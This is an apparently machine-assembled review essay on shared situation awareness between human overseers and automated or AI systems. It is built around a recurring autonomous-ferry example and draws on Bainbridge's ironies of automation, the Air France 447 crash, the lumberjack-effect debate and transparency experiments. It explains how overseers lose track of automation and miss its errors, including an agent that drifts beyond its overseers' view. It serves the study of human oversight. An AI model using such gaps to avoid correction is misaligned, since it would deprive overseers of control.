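One way to detect mismatched mental models in a team is Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 demonstration of this by Seo and colleagues in simulated healthcare teams. The software starts with a description of the task and of how people with different beliefs would behave, then infers what team members believe from what they do.

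For example, suppose that the ferry can't find a safe way past an obstacle and asks the operator to take over. From past sessions, the software puts the chance that the operator has noticed the request at 70%. Operators who have noticed touch the controls within ten seconds nine times out of ten, while those who haven't noticed happen to do so one time in ten. Ten seconds pass and nobody touches anything. The chance that the operator has noticed is now:

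(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.21

The estimate has dropped from 70% to 21%, which is a good reason to sound a louder alarm or stop the ferry.

This works only if the software has a correct model of the task. If it has labelled the sailing boat a buoy, it will calculate that its route is safe and that a fully informed operator would have no reason to touch the controls. It will then treat the operator's inaction as evidence that they are well informed. The mistake about the harbour thus carries over into the software's model of the operator, which will be least reliable when the operator's help matters most.

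The National Academies consider it an open question whether a machine performs better when it has a model of its operator. They also ask how the operator would understand the resulting changes in the machine's behaviour. If an autonomous ferry slows down whenever its operator seems distracted, the operator sees it slow down for no visible reason.

AI agents already do some of this modelling. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that these agents infer what their users want and anticipate how they will respond, so the output may rest on a preference the user never stated. The user also forms a model of the agent, and each model depends partly on the other. A plan that fits the user's wishes well may get less scrutiny than it should.

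### Three rival accounts

Everything so far assumes that each party has its own awareness and that a researcher can compare the two. Three other schools of thought start from different assumptions.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues hold that awareness belongs to the whole system. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) summarise this theory of distributed situation awareness, which Stanton and colleagues set out in 2006, in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*. People and equipment each hold part of the picture, shaped by their own goals. These parts need to be compatible but not identical, and each party passes on only as much as the next can interpret and use. In this view, the operator and the software can describe the boat differently, provided that whichever of them has to act receives the information that it can't move.

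The idea of common ground comes from the study of conversation. Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich and David Woods applied it to teams in 2005, and the National Academies use their definition, which is the "mutual knowledge, beliefs, and assumptions" that people need when their actions depend on each other. People build and repair common ground in conversation by acknowledging what they have heard, asking what was meant and correcting each other. If the operator tells a human helmsman that the boat ahead is adrift, the helmsman says "adrift, slowing down", and both know the message has arrived. But if the operator types the same words and the screen shows "route confirmed", the operator can't tell whether the message changed anything.

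Language models talk much more fluently than this, but their fluency can hide the same lack of common ground. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which found that language models made fewer of these acknowledgements and clarifications than people did in the same dialogues. The models' replies tended to depend on common ground that nobody had established.

The third school treats awareness as something a team does through interaction. Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and Jennifer Winner defined team awareness in 2006 as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions", a phrase that Saner and colleagues quote alongside Endsley's definition. In this view, communication is the team's thinking, so a researcher can observe that thinking directly instead of inferring it from what each member remembers. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, supports part of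 this view, concluding that shared knowledge helps teams in fairly stable settings, while teams in fast-changing ones depend more on well-timed communication. It also describes research in which teams that included a machine exchanged fewer messages than all-human teams, and did better when members passed on information without waiting to be asked.

Each account would have a researcher record something different on the ferry:

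| Account | Where awareness is | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Shared awareness | In each party, for the items both need | Whether the operator's answers and the software's data match each other and the truth |
| Distributed awareness | In the whole system | Whether news of the drifting boat reached the part that needed it, in a usable form |
| Common ground | In what the parties mutually know | Whether each message got an acknowledgement, a question or a correction |
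| Team interaction | In the exchange itself | How the team responds, and how quickly, when the boat loses the wind |

The results could conflict. Suppose that the operator sees the sails go slack and presses the stop button at once. The software still classifies the object as a buoy, so the operator and the software have no shared awareness of the boat. But the party that needed the information had it and acted in time, so the crossing counts as a success for distributed awareness and for team interaction. The lack of shared awareness starts to matter if the operator goes off shift a minute later and the ferry resumes its route around the "buoy".

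For now, shared awareness is a more practical concept than common ground. The National Academies note that researchers have found common ground hard to apply and have few ways to measure it, whereas they can measure shared awareness with the existing freeze technique. The Academies cite four studies in which shared awareness predicted team performance, but this count has the same weakness as Endsley's count for individual awareness.

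### Tool or teammate?

Comparing an operator's awareness with a machine's may be a mistake if machines have none. In 1997 Endsley and Jones wrote that awareness "exists only in the cognition of the human mind". The aviation safety magazine HindSight (2016) observed that accounts of shared awareness still covered only human team members. But by 2023 Endsley was writing about a growing need for shared awareness between people and their "AI teammates".

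Gao and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should describe people and AI systems in the same terms. In their framework, each repeatedly uses a model of the situation to guide what it looks for, then updates the model based on what it finds. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) agrees that simple machines have no awareness but treats AI agents as capable of it, and calls for designs that correspond to human psychological processes. This correspondence seems unnecessary, since a radar measures distance correctly without working like an eye.

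Humr and colleagues take the opposite side and conclude that intelligent machines cannot generate shared awareness with people. They give three reasons:

- A system needs at least as many possible responses as its surroundings have ways of disturbing it, and machines have too few sensors and actions for a complicated world.
- Machines cannot reason about what would have happened if things had been different, which people do all the time when they plan and learn.
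- Machines lack the kind of feedback that pain and pleasure provide.

The first is a serious limitation, but on the ferry it applies almost equally to the operator, who has the same cameras and a stop button. The second is less convincing than it was, because route-planning software works out what would happen under manoeuvres it doesn't choose, and people now routinely get sensible answers to what-if questions from language models. The third is true of the ferry's software, which has nothing to lose in a collision, but it seems a better reason for keeping a person in charge than for denying that the software's data can match what the operator knows. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman has raised a related doubt about machine awareness in war, where the stakes are much higher.

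In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) put that question to other human factors researchers on an HFES forum. Cooke replied that machines can be teammates the way search dogs are, and that it may help to think of them as "members of another species". This fits the usual definition of a team, which doesn't require every member to be human, as the National Academies note. Michael Rayo, an engineer at Ohio State University, thought it dangerous to call such systems tools, because the word hides how much a machine's conclusions shape the thinking of the person who receives them. He preferred to design for the joint activity of people and machines, with machines that people can observe, predict and direct.

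Calling a machine a "teammate" is also risky. Another participant, Stephanie Tulk Jesso, cited a 2014 experiment in which giving a self-driving car a human name and voice raised people's trust in it. An operator who thinks of the ferry as a colleague may expect it to speak up when it is unsure, as a colleague would. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University doubted that either label was useful. He argued that what matters is whether people have an accurate mental model of what the machine can do for them and to them.

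Gilbert's answer is the most helpful one for an overseer, and researchers can measure shared awareness without settling the remaining questions. Lindley and colleagues use "understands" only as shorthand for the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces. That sense is enough for the ferry table, where the software's data contain the false entry "mooring buoy", which conflicts with the operator's view. Common ground is more demanding because each party must keep track of what the other knows and respond when communication fails. The ferry's software does none of this, though some machines do a little.

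### Is more sharing always better?

Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* that much research on people and robots wrongly assumes that everyone should be shown everything. They interviewed sixteen people who had worked repeatedly with robots in fields such as search and rescue, fruit picking, mining and surgery. All sixteen agreed that the awareness they needed changed during a mission.

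Operators needed more awareness when the surroundings were difficult, when a robot might hurt someone and when one person oversaw several robots, although that person could follow each robot only in general terms. More capable robots usually required less awareness from their operators. But when a robot could change its own level of autonomy, operators sometimes needed more, because they had to notice each change and judge whether it was a good idea.

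Senaratne and colleagues compare the awareness a person has with the awareness the situation requires. The two can differ in five ways. Awareness can be incomplete or inaccurate. It can be late, as when an operator takes thirty seconds to realise that a ferry needs help, or lost, when the operator never realises. It can also be excessive, which may do no immediate harm but tires the person and leaves less attention for anything else.

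The interviews support the claim that needs vary better than the claim that too much awareness does harm. Fourteen of the sixteen participants worked in robotics research or engineering, and the interviewers asked them how the required level of awareness fluctuated, which assumes that it does. Nobody measured what the participants knew or whether knowing too much slowed them down. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, an earlier study of 39 fighter pilots by Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, offers some indirect support. It found a strongly curved relationship between team awareness and performance, so the same gain in awareness matters more for performance at some levels than at others.

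The "know everything" view comes from how designers and experimenters have used the theory of shared awareness. They have added cameras, maps and alerts and counted any rise in awareness as a success. The theory itself limited sharing to the overlap from the start.

Giving the machine more information has limits too. Developers often write files of background instructions for AI agents to read before they start work. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that these files made the agents more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful. Lindley and colleagues argue that such results occur because a record can stay the same while its significance changes. Suppose the operator tells the ferry at noon to keep strictly to the timetable because a patient on board has a hospital appointment. By two o'clock the patient has left the ferry.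 Both the operator and the ferry can still read the instruction, but only the operator knows that the reason for it has lapsed. Lindley and colleagues base their argument on two small studies of teams and their own experience with agents, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the resulting framework.

Lou and colleagues raise a more basic worry, which is also untested. Theories of team awareness assume that people and machines converge on a shared understanding as they keep exchanging information. But an AI agent may revise its plan mid-task, and an update may change how it behaves from one day to the next, so agreement at one moment is weak evidence of agreement later. They warn that people can share awareness with an agent and still lose oversight of it.

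If people should know only what they need, someone has to decide what that is. Endsley and Jones recognised this difficulty in 1997. A pilot dodging a missile has no active interest in the height of the ground, and may therefore fly into it. People need some information that serves none of their current goals, so that they can tell when those goals should change. An interface that adapts to the operator's needs has to estimate them from the software's own assessment of the situation. If it hid harmless objects to spare the operator's attention, it would also hide the sailing boat, which the software has misclassified as a buoy.

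## Why do people lose track when automation does the work?

Deciding what an operator needs to know is wasted effort if the operator has stopped following the crossing. This happens even to conscientious people. In the classic explanation, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial process plants where computers had taken over much of the control and people stayed on in case something went wrong. She argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder.

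Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Someone who runs the plant by hand is fairly well prepared for both, because controlling it all day keeps them practised and aware of its current state. Someone who only watches gets neither the practice nor the up-to-date knowledge. The fault that forces them to take over is also likely to be unusual, so they need more skill than a regular controller but probably have less.

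Practice wouldn't solve every problem with monitoring. Companies install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve decisions it wasn't good enough to make. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible, which seems right wherever a company bought the machine for its better judgement. It is too strong for the ferry, whose operator can recognise a drifting boat when the software can't.

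Bainbridge described a plant whose operators would start running it by hand at night unless a manager was there to stop them. She used the story to show how much skill matters to people whose job has become "very boring but very responsible". The operators were also, perhaps unintentionally, maintaining the skills they would need in an emergency.

### How people fall out of the loop

When people supervising automation have to take over, they respond more slowly, or less well, than people who were already doing the job. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and several mechanisms contribute to it.

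One reason is that people can't stay vigilant when little is happening. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. She concluded that an alarm has to do the watching, and then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Making operators keep a log was a traditional way to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply strictly to the ferry's operator, who has a busy harbour to look at, though a foggy crossing at night would be closer to the experiments.

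A complacent operator, by contrast, could pay attention but has learned that it is rarely worth the effort. If the software has labelled the last nine thousand objects correctly, checking the next label will almost certainly reveal no error. An operator watching several ferries is right to spend less time on the reliable ones, but the same habit leaves the rare error unchecked. Dekker and Hollnagel objected that "complacency" merely relabels a failure. The word is more useful when it refers to something a researcher can count, such as how often the operator opens the camera view.

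People can also watch attentively and still understand less than if they were doing the work. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task. Participants had different levels of help from an expert system, a program that uses rules to recommend decisions, ranging from no help to letting the system decide. When the system failed, those who had relied on it more took longer to decide and were less aware of the situation. Their perception was largely intact, but they understood less of what was happening.

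Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route must work out how the facts relate to each other, but can skip that step when watching a machine choose. On the ferry, a passive operator could correctly report a boat 280 metres ahead with slack sails without ever asking where it will be in ninety seconds.

This understanding takes time to rebuild. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were building up predictions and decisions they could use later, not just collecting readings. An operator who has to take over at once must act without these.

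Automation can also remove feedback that would have warned a person of trouble. Suppose a strengthening current pushes the ferry sideways and the software corrects by turning the rudder further and further. The ferry holds a straight course on the screen until the rudder reaches its limit, and then it swings off course. A helmsman would have felt the change through the wheel several minutes earlier. Bainbridge described how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge*, a study of the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, concludes that automation postpones the consequences of an error and delays the chance to detect it.

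Mode confusion occurs when a person misjudges which mode a machine is in. If the ferry stops for obstacles in one mode and steers around them in another, an operator who mistakes the second mode for the first will wrongly expect it to stop. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites Gawron's 2019 review of 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013. Endsley later sorted these cases and found that 38% involved someone accidentally selecting the wrong mode or disengaging the system, and 58% involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. The cases show how automated flights go wrong, but because they include only accidents, they can't show how often this happens or how many accidents automation prevented.

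Finally, people lose skills they don't practise. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator can bring a plant's output to a new level quickly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. After years of monitoring, an expert may be inexperienced again. If the output then swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last adjustment. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of monitoring operators was relying on skills from years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. The same worry now applies to people who delegate their work to AI agents.

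She concluded from this that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, as it cruised on autopilot at 35,000 feet, the captain left the cockpit for a rest, leaving two copilots in charge. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

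The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up much too sharply for that altitude. The aeroplane climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed and told him several times to descend, but he only partly corrected the climb. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the aeroplane was stalling, which means its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not identify the stall either. The aeroplane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

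Poor vigilance and complacency explain little of this. According to the official French investigation, the copilots had been discussing the turbulence ahead and had changed course to avoid bad weather a couple of minutes before the autopilot disconnected. They were awake, busy and somewhat worried. Within about ten seconds of the disconnection, they recognised that they had lost their speed readings.

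Missing feedback explains much more. The flight computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message on the pilots' screen showed this. The screen instead listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the messages changed quickly as new ones took priority. One copilot spent crucial seconds reading out messages that did not point him to the right procedure.

The stall warning was also misleading. Whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that the warning depended on, so it went silent while the aeroplane was deep in the stall. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it restored the readings and set off the warning again. At least twice, the pilot seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

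There was probably mode confusion too. The fault had switched the flight controls to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The copilot who was not flying called out this change, but the investigators thought the one flying might not have understood what it meant and might still have believed that the aeroplane couldn't stall. Guidance bars on his display had also disappeared and come back in a different mode, which now directed a climb, and nobody called out that change.

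Neither copilot had been trained in the air to fly by hand or use the unreliable-speed procedure at high altitude. They had practised approaching a stall in a simulator, at low altitude, when they knew it was coming. Bainbridge had predicted this gap. The autopilot normally flew the high-altitude part of the journey, so the pilots had little chance to learn how the aeroplane handled there.

Both men knew about the original fault, but they had no shared understanding of what each was doing about it. Each had a small sidestick, and neither could easily see how the other was moving his. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to achieve, and his colleague was busy with the messages and did not notice the climb at first.

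When the investigators looked at earlier flights that had lost their speed readings, they found that other crews had also doubted the stall warning, and that none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre. The two pilots' failure to react could therefore be expected of crews in general. But the other crews kept control, so the design and the training made the accident possible but not inevitable.

### The automation conundrum

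Endsley generalised from accidents and experiments to what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* defines more automation as covering more functions or longer sequences of tasks, operating at a higher level, or staying on for longer.

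Despite the conundrum, better automation can still reduce accidents, even when it makes the operator worse at catching mistakes. Suppose the ferry's software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 crossings and the operator catches eight out of ten. That leaves two collisions in 10,000 crossings. An upgrade then reduces the mistakes to one in 10,000 crossings, but the operator, who now rarely sees one, catches only four out of ten. Collisions still fall by 70%, to 0.6 in 10,000 crossings.

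The company could still badly underestimate the number of collisions if it assumed that the operator would go on catching eight mistakes out of ten. It would expect 0.2 collisions in 10,000 crossings, a third of the true figure. An overseer's past record of catching errors is a poor guide to what share they will catch after the software improves.

In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (2021), a talk for NASA, psychologist Christopher Wickens describes a "lumberjack effect", in which automation helps while it is correct and hurts when it fails. If the effect holds, then as the degree of automation rises, routine work should go better and feel easier, but awareness and performance after a failure should get worse.

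### Testing the trade-off in eighteen experiments

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base their argument in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) on a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them published with another colleague. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

The experiments covered tasks as different as flying and running a process plant, so the researchers ranked the degree of automation separately within each experiment. Manual work ranked zero, and a version of the system ranked higher if it did more at a given stage of the work or took over a later stage. This method could not have ranked two systems that were each more automated than the other at a different stage, but none of the 18 experiments compared such systems.

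They then ranked the results, treating two versions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measured how well the two rankings matched. With three versions of a system there are three pairs to compare. If the more automated version performs better in every pair, tau is (3 − 0) ÷ 3 = 1. If it does better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33. A negative value means that more automation tends to go with lower scores, and there is a correction for ties. Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were:

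| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

All four results are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the benefit for routine performance is strong. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if automation made no difference. The workload result is probably weaker than it looks, because its published test statistic, −1.284 for 12 experiments, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. The p-value for awareness is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, but rose in two and showed no clear change in four.

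The awareness score also mixed two kinds of evidence. Some experiments questioned participants directly, as SAGAT does, while others counted errors that suggested a lack of awareness, such as following wrong advice from the machine. Using those errors as evidence of lost awareness is circular in the way Flach criticised.

The most useful finding for designers concerned the difference between systems that only analyse information and systems that also choose actions. Six experiments had compared the two. The correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was 0.68, while the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, much worse than the −0.34 across all experiments. The proposed explanation was that people who choose actions themselves have to keep thinking about the situation, which prepares them to take over. This fits what Endsley and Kiris concluded about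 passive processing. But only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is promising but not established.

On the ferry, this would favour software that identifies vessels and predicts their courses but leaves the operator to choose the manoeuvre. The operator would be better prepared for a failure but would lose some of the benefit of automation in routine crossings. The meta-analysis found no middle setting that avoids this trade-off, despite earlier suggestions that a medium degree of automation is best.

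### Nuclear operators who showed no trade-off

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four and found little support for the lumberjack effect. Three of them measured awareness, and the rank correlation was zero in each. Only one measured performance after a failure, and its correlation was also zero. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from students with a few hours' training may not apply to a power station.

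These zeros are hard to interpret because the ranking method counts any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition. Experiments that small would often produce ties even if automation had a real effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning also reported an experiment of their own in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures on the system that relieves pressure in the plant, using software that had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. During each session a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice it and close off the line. With more automation, the crews' awareness went up, but their workload and how well they handled the stuck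 valve did not change.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). The argument resumed in 2024, when Endsley joined, largely on Wickens's side.

The most important objection is that the valve failed while the supporting software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose the automation they depend on, or when it misleads them. Software that helps a crew manage faults might well improve their response to a stuck valve, as long as the software keeps working. On the ferry, this would be like making the engine fail to test whether people rely too much on the steering software.

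Endsley disagreed with Wickens and considered the stuck valve representative of many real automation failures. Skraaning and Jamieson pointed out that the valve also prevented the software from moving on to the next step. They favour a broad definition of failure because operators care about losing the machine's help, not about which component caused the loss. This is reasonable for accident prevention in general, but the software in their experiment never gave anyone a wrong answer, so the experiment reveals little about an operator whose screen shows a sailing boat as a mooring buoy.

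Another objection was to the measure of awareness. After each session, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues replied that someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The questionnaire seems to have measured something closer to a mental model than to situation awareness. Endsley added that by the end of a session, operators might have worked out what they had not understood at the time.

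Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout the session, so the operators weren't judging a single event in hindsight. They also accused their critics of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures of awareness too. The accusation is fair, but it weakens the evidence on both sides. Researchers still disagree about the concept of situation awareness itself, which *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends against a 2024 critique that called such concepts invalid.

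Wickens and colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down what the operators reported. The crews felt more out of the loop with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning said that this might reflect unfamiliarity with the software, or a dislike of it. People judge their own awareness badly, so these ratings are weak evidence, but it is odd that the crews felt less involved while scoring higher on awareness.

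With only eight crews, the experiment might have missed a real effect on performance. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect. Endsley suspected that crews who had seen one valve stick would expect the next. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that some crews never found the solution. Their case seems stronger than Endsley's on this part of the argument.

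The last objection is that the experiment measured only one side of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that it had no measure of routine performance.

The experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that more automation always reduces awareness or makes people worse at handling faults, but it doesn't show that experts are immune to the lumberjack effect. Endsley says the effect is probabilistic, so a few contrary results can't refute it, and cites the airline accidents as evidence that it happens to experienced professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model predicts a general effect of automation, so its defenders can't explain away each failed prediction by citing special circumstances.

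An experiment could settle more of this by giving licensed crews software that usually works but occasionally misleads them, measuring their performance in both cases, and asking them about the state of the plant as events unfold. Studying more realistic failures had wide support in the 2024 exchange. One contribution reviewed driving experiments and found that most used much the same kind of takeover. Only two included a failure that arose from the wider system, such as automation working as intended in conditions it wasn't designed for.

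### What people do with the attention they save

Experiments may disagree partly because people use the attention that automation frees in different ways. Bainbridge described a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions when an autopilot was on, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. But when the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more with the autopilot on, perhaps because it gave them time to think.

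Driving research shows a similar split. In 2014, De Winter and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and with cars that also steered themselves. Drivers could be more aware than people driving manually if they had a reason or instructions to look for things on the road, but they became less aware if they turned their freed attention to other tasks.

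This may help explain why awareness rose in some of the 18 experiments and fell in others. It may also explain the result with the nuclear crews, who were trained to watch the plant and had little else to attend to. Endsley argued similarly in 2024 that the benefit tends to disappear when people have competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson objected that their crews had dealt with several problems at once. But those problems were all with the same plant, so working on one could still help a crew keep track of the others, whereas answering an email doesn't help a driver keep track of the road.

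More awareness during normal driving may not mean a faster response in an emergency. In one simulator experiment, drivers whose car steered itself reacted to critical events much later than drivers in full control. They tended to respond only after an alarm warned them of a collision. They may have lost track of the road or relied on the alarm.

The ferry's operator may have no say in how to use the attention that automation frees. If better software reduces the supervision each crossing needs, the company has an obvious reason to assign the operator more ferries. The operator then spends the time saved on one crossing watching another, which doesn't help them notice the sailing boat drifting into the first ferry's path.

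## Can displays, alerts and handovers restore the shared picture?

An operator who returns to the first ferry after several minutes with another has to catch up quickly. A good display could help by making the software's mistake about the sailing boat hard to miss. Designers discuss such displays in terms of transparency and explainability, which help at different times, although many people use the words interchangeably.

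Transparency means showing the user, while the system runs, what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. On the ferry, the screen might read "holding speed, buoy ahead", and the operator depends on this live display during the crossing. Explainability means giving reasons for a system's output, usually after the fact. An evening report might explain that the software mistook the boat for a buoy because the boat had hardly moved for a minute. The National Academies expect explanations to help mainly by improving people's mental models, so an operator who reads the report should be warier of small, still objects the next day.

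Verhagen (2026) defines transparency and explainability differently in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology. In the thesis, transparency means disclosing information and explainability means clarifying it, so one live display can do both. This distinction is tidier, but timing matters more to an overseer, who can't use a clear explanation that arrives after a collision. Some researchers doubt that live information is the answer. The National Academies cite a 2021 argument by Miller that people in demanding military settings are too busy to evaluate an AI system while it works, and should learn its logic in training beforehand or in reviews afterwards.

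### Three levels on the ferry's screen

Most recent experiments on transparency start from a model by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. It borrows Endsley's three levels of awareness and asks what a display must show to support each of them. For the ferry and the drifting boat, the answer might look like this:

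| Level | What the display shows | On the ferry's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's present state, goal and plan | "Crossing to east pier at 6 knots. Passing object ahead." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considered | "Object is a mooring buoy. No need to slow down." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Clearance in 90 seconds: 40 metres. Label 71% certain." |

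The second level gives the operator the best chance of catching the mistake, because anyone who can see slack sails on the video will know that the word "buoy" is wrong. The projected clearance is misleading by itself, because the software calculated it for a stationary object. The 71% confidence figure gives the operator a reason to look again, but a mistaken figure of 98% would have given them a reason not to.

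Chen and colleagues don't require the operator to work through the levels in order. When time is short, they suggest, the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough. On the ferry, showing only those two would remove the one word that exposes the error, so a designer needs to know which mistakes the software tends to make before deciding what to leave out.

They also make clear that more transparency should not always produce more trust. A transparent display should help operators accept good advice and reject bad advice, so if the software is unreliable, seeing how it works ought to lower their trust. In many later experiments, researchers nevertheless report a rise in trust as a benefit, although it is one only if the machine is reliable.

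### More information, better decisions?

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, ran the best-known test of the model. Participants sent several kinds of unmanned vehicle on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a backup. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The first display gave only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage, and the third added its uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

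A review by Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, and the National Academies give the results between them:

| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | About 76% | Baseline |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | Up 12 points |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | Up another 14 points |

The uncertainty information hardly changed how often people accepted good advice, but it helped them reject bad advice, which is what the ferry's operator needs to do. Chen and colleagues had expected the extra information to increase workload, but neither workload nor response time went up.

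However, errors were easier to catch in the experiment than they would be on the ferry. The advice was wrong in three of the eight missions, so participants had little reason to become complacent, and they had been told the facts that made it wrong. An operator who has seen nine thousand correct labels has more reason to become complacent.

Later results were less consistent. Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including this one, and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes made it worse. In one of the five, an agent advised participants to reroute a convoy because of dense fog. The fullest version of the message also gave the age of the report but didn't indicate what to conclude from it, which seems to have left people less sure what to do. Another of the studies measured awareness with SAGAT, the freeze technique. Awareness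 improved when the display added reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also added uncertainty.

The most worrying result for an overseer comes from *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), which pooled the group's six experiments on a task much like Mercado's. Participants chose between two vehicles after a program called the Recommender suggested one. With more transparency, people decided faster, reported less workload, trusted the program more and used its advice more accurately overall. But the whole gain in accuracy came from accepting good advice more often. People were no better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with whatever the program proposed.

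In the two newest experiments, participants could have found the Recommender's mistakes by checking the fuller display. The Recommender was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked something like rain on the route or miscalculated its effect, and the display showed a missing symbol or a wrong number. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A neat graph with a green border around the recommended vehicle may give the impression that someone has already checked the recommendation.

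Average accuracy can rise even when operators catch no more errors. Suppose a new display raises the acceptance of good advice by five percentage points and leaves the rejection of bad advice unchanged. If the program is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises by four points. The display still helps on a ferry that waits for approval, because the operator will hold up fewer sensible manoeuvres. It doesn't help on a ferry that acts unless someone vetoes it, because those manoeuvres would have gone ahead anyway.

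Tatasciore and colleagues hoped people would study the extra information more closely if they had asked for it. Participants who could choose asked for it on 41% of missions, mostly the ones that looked difficult. They did not ask more often when a mistake would cost them a larger share of their bonus, and their accuracy did not improve. This design is particularly weak when a boat is mislabelled, because the crossing looks easy to an operator who trusts the label.

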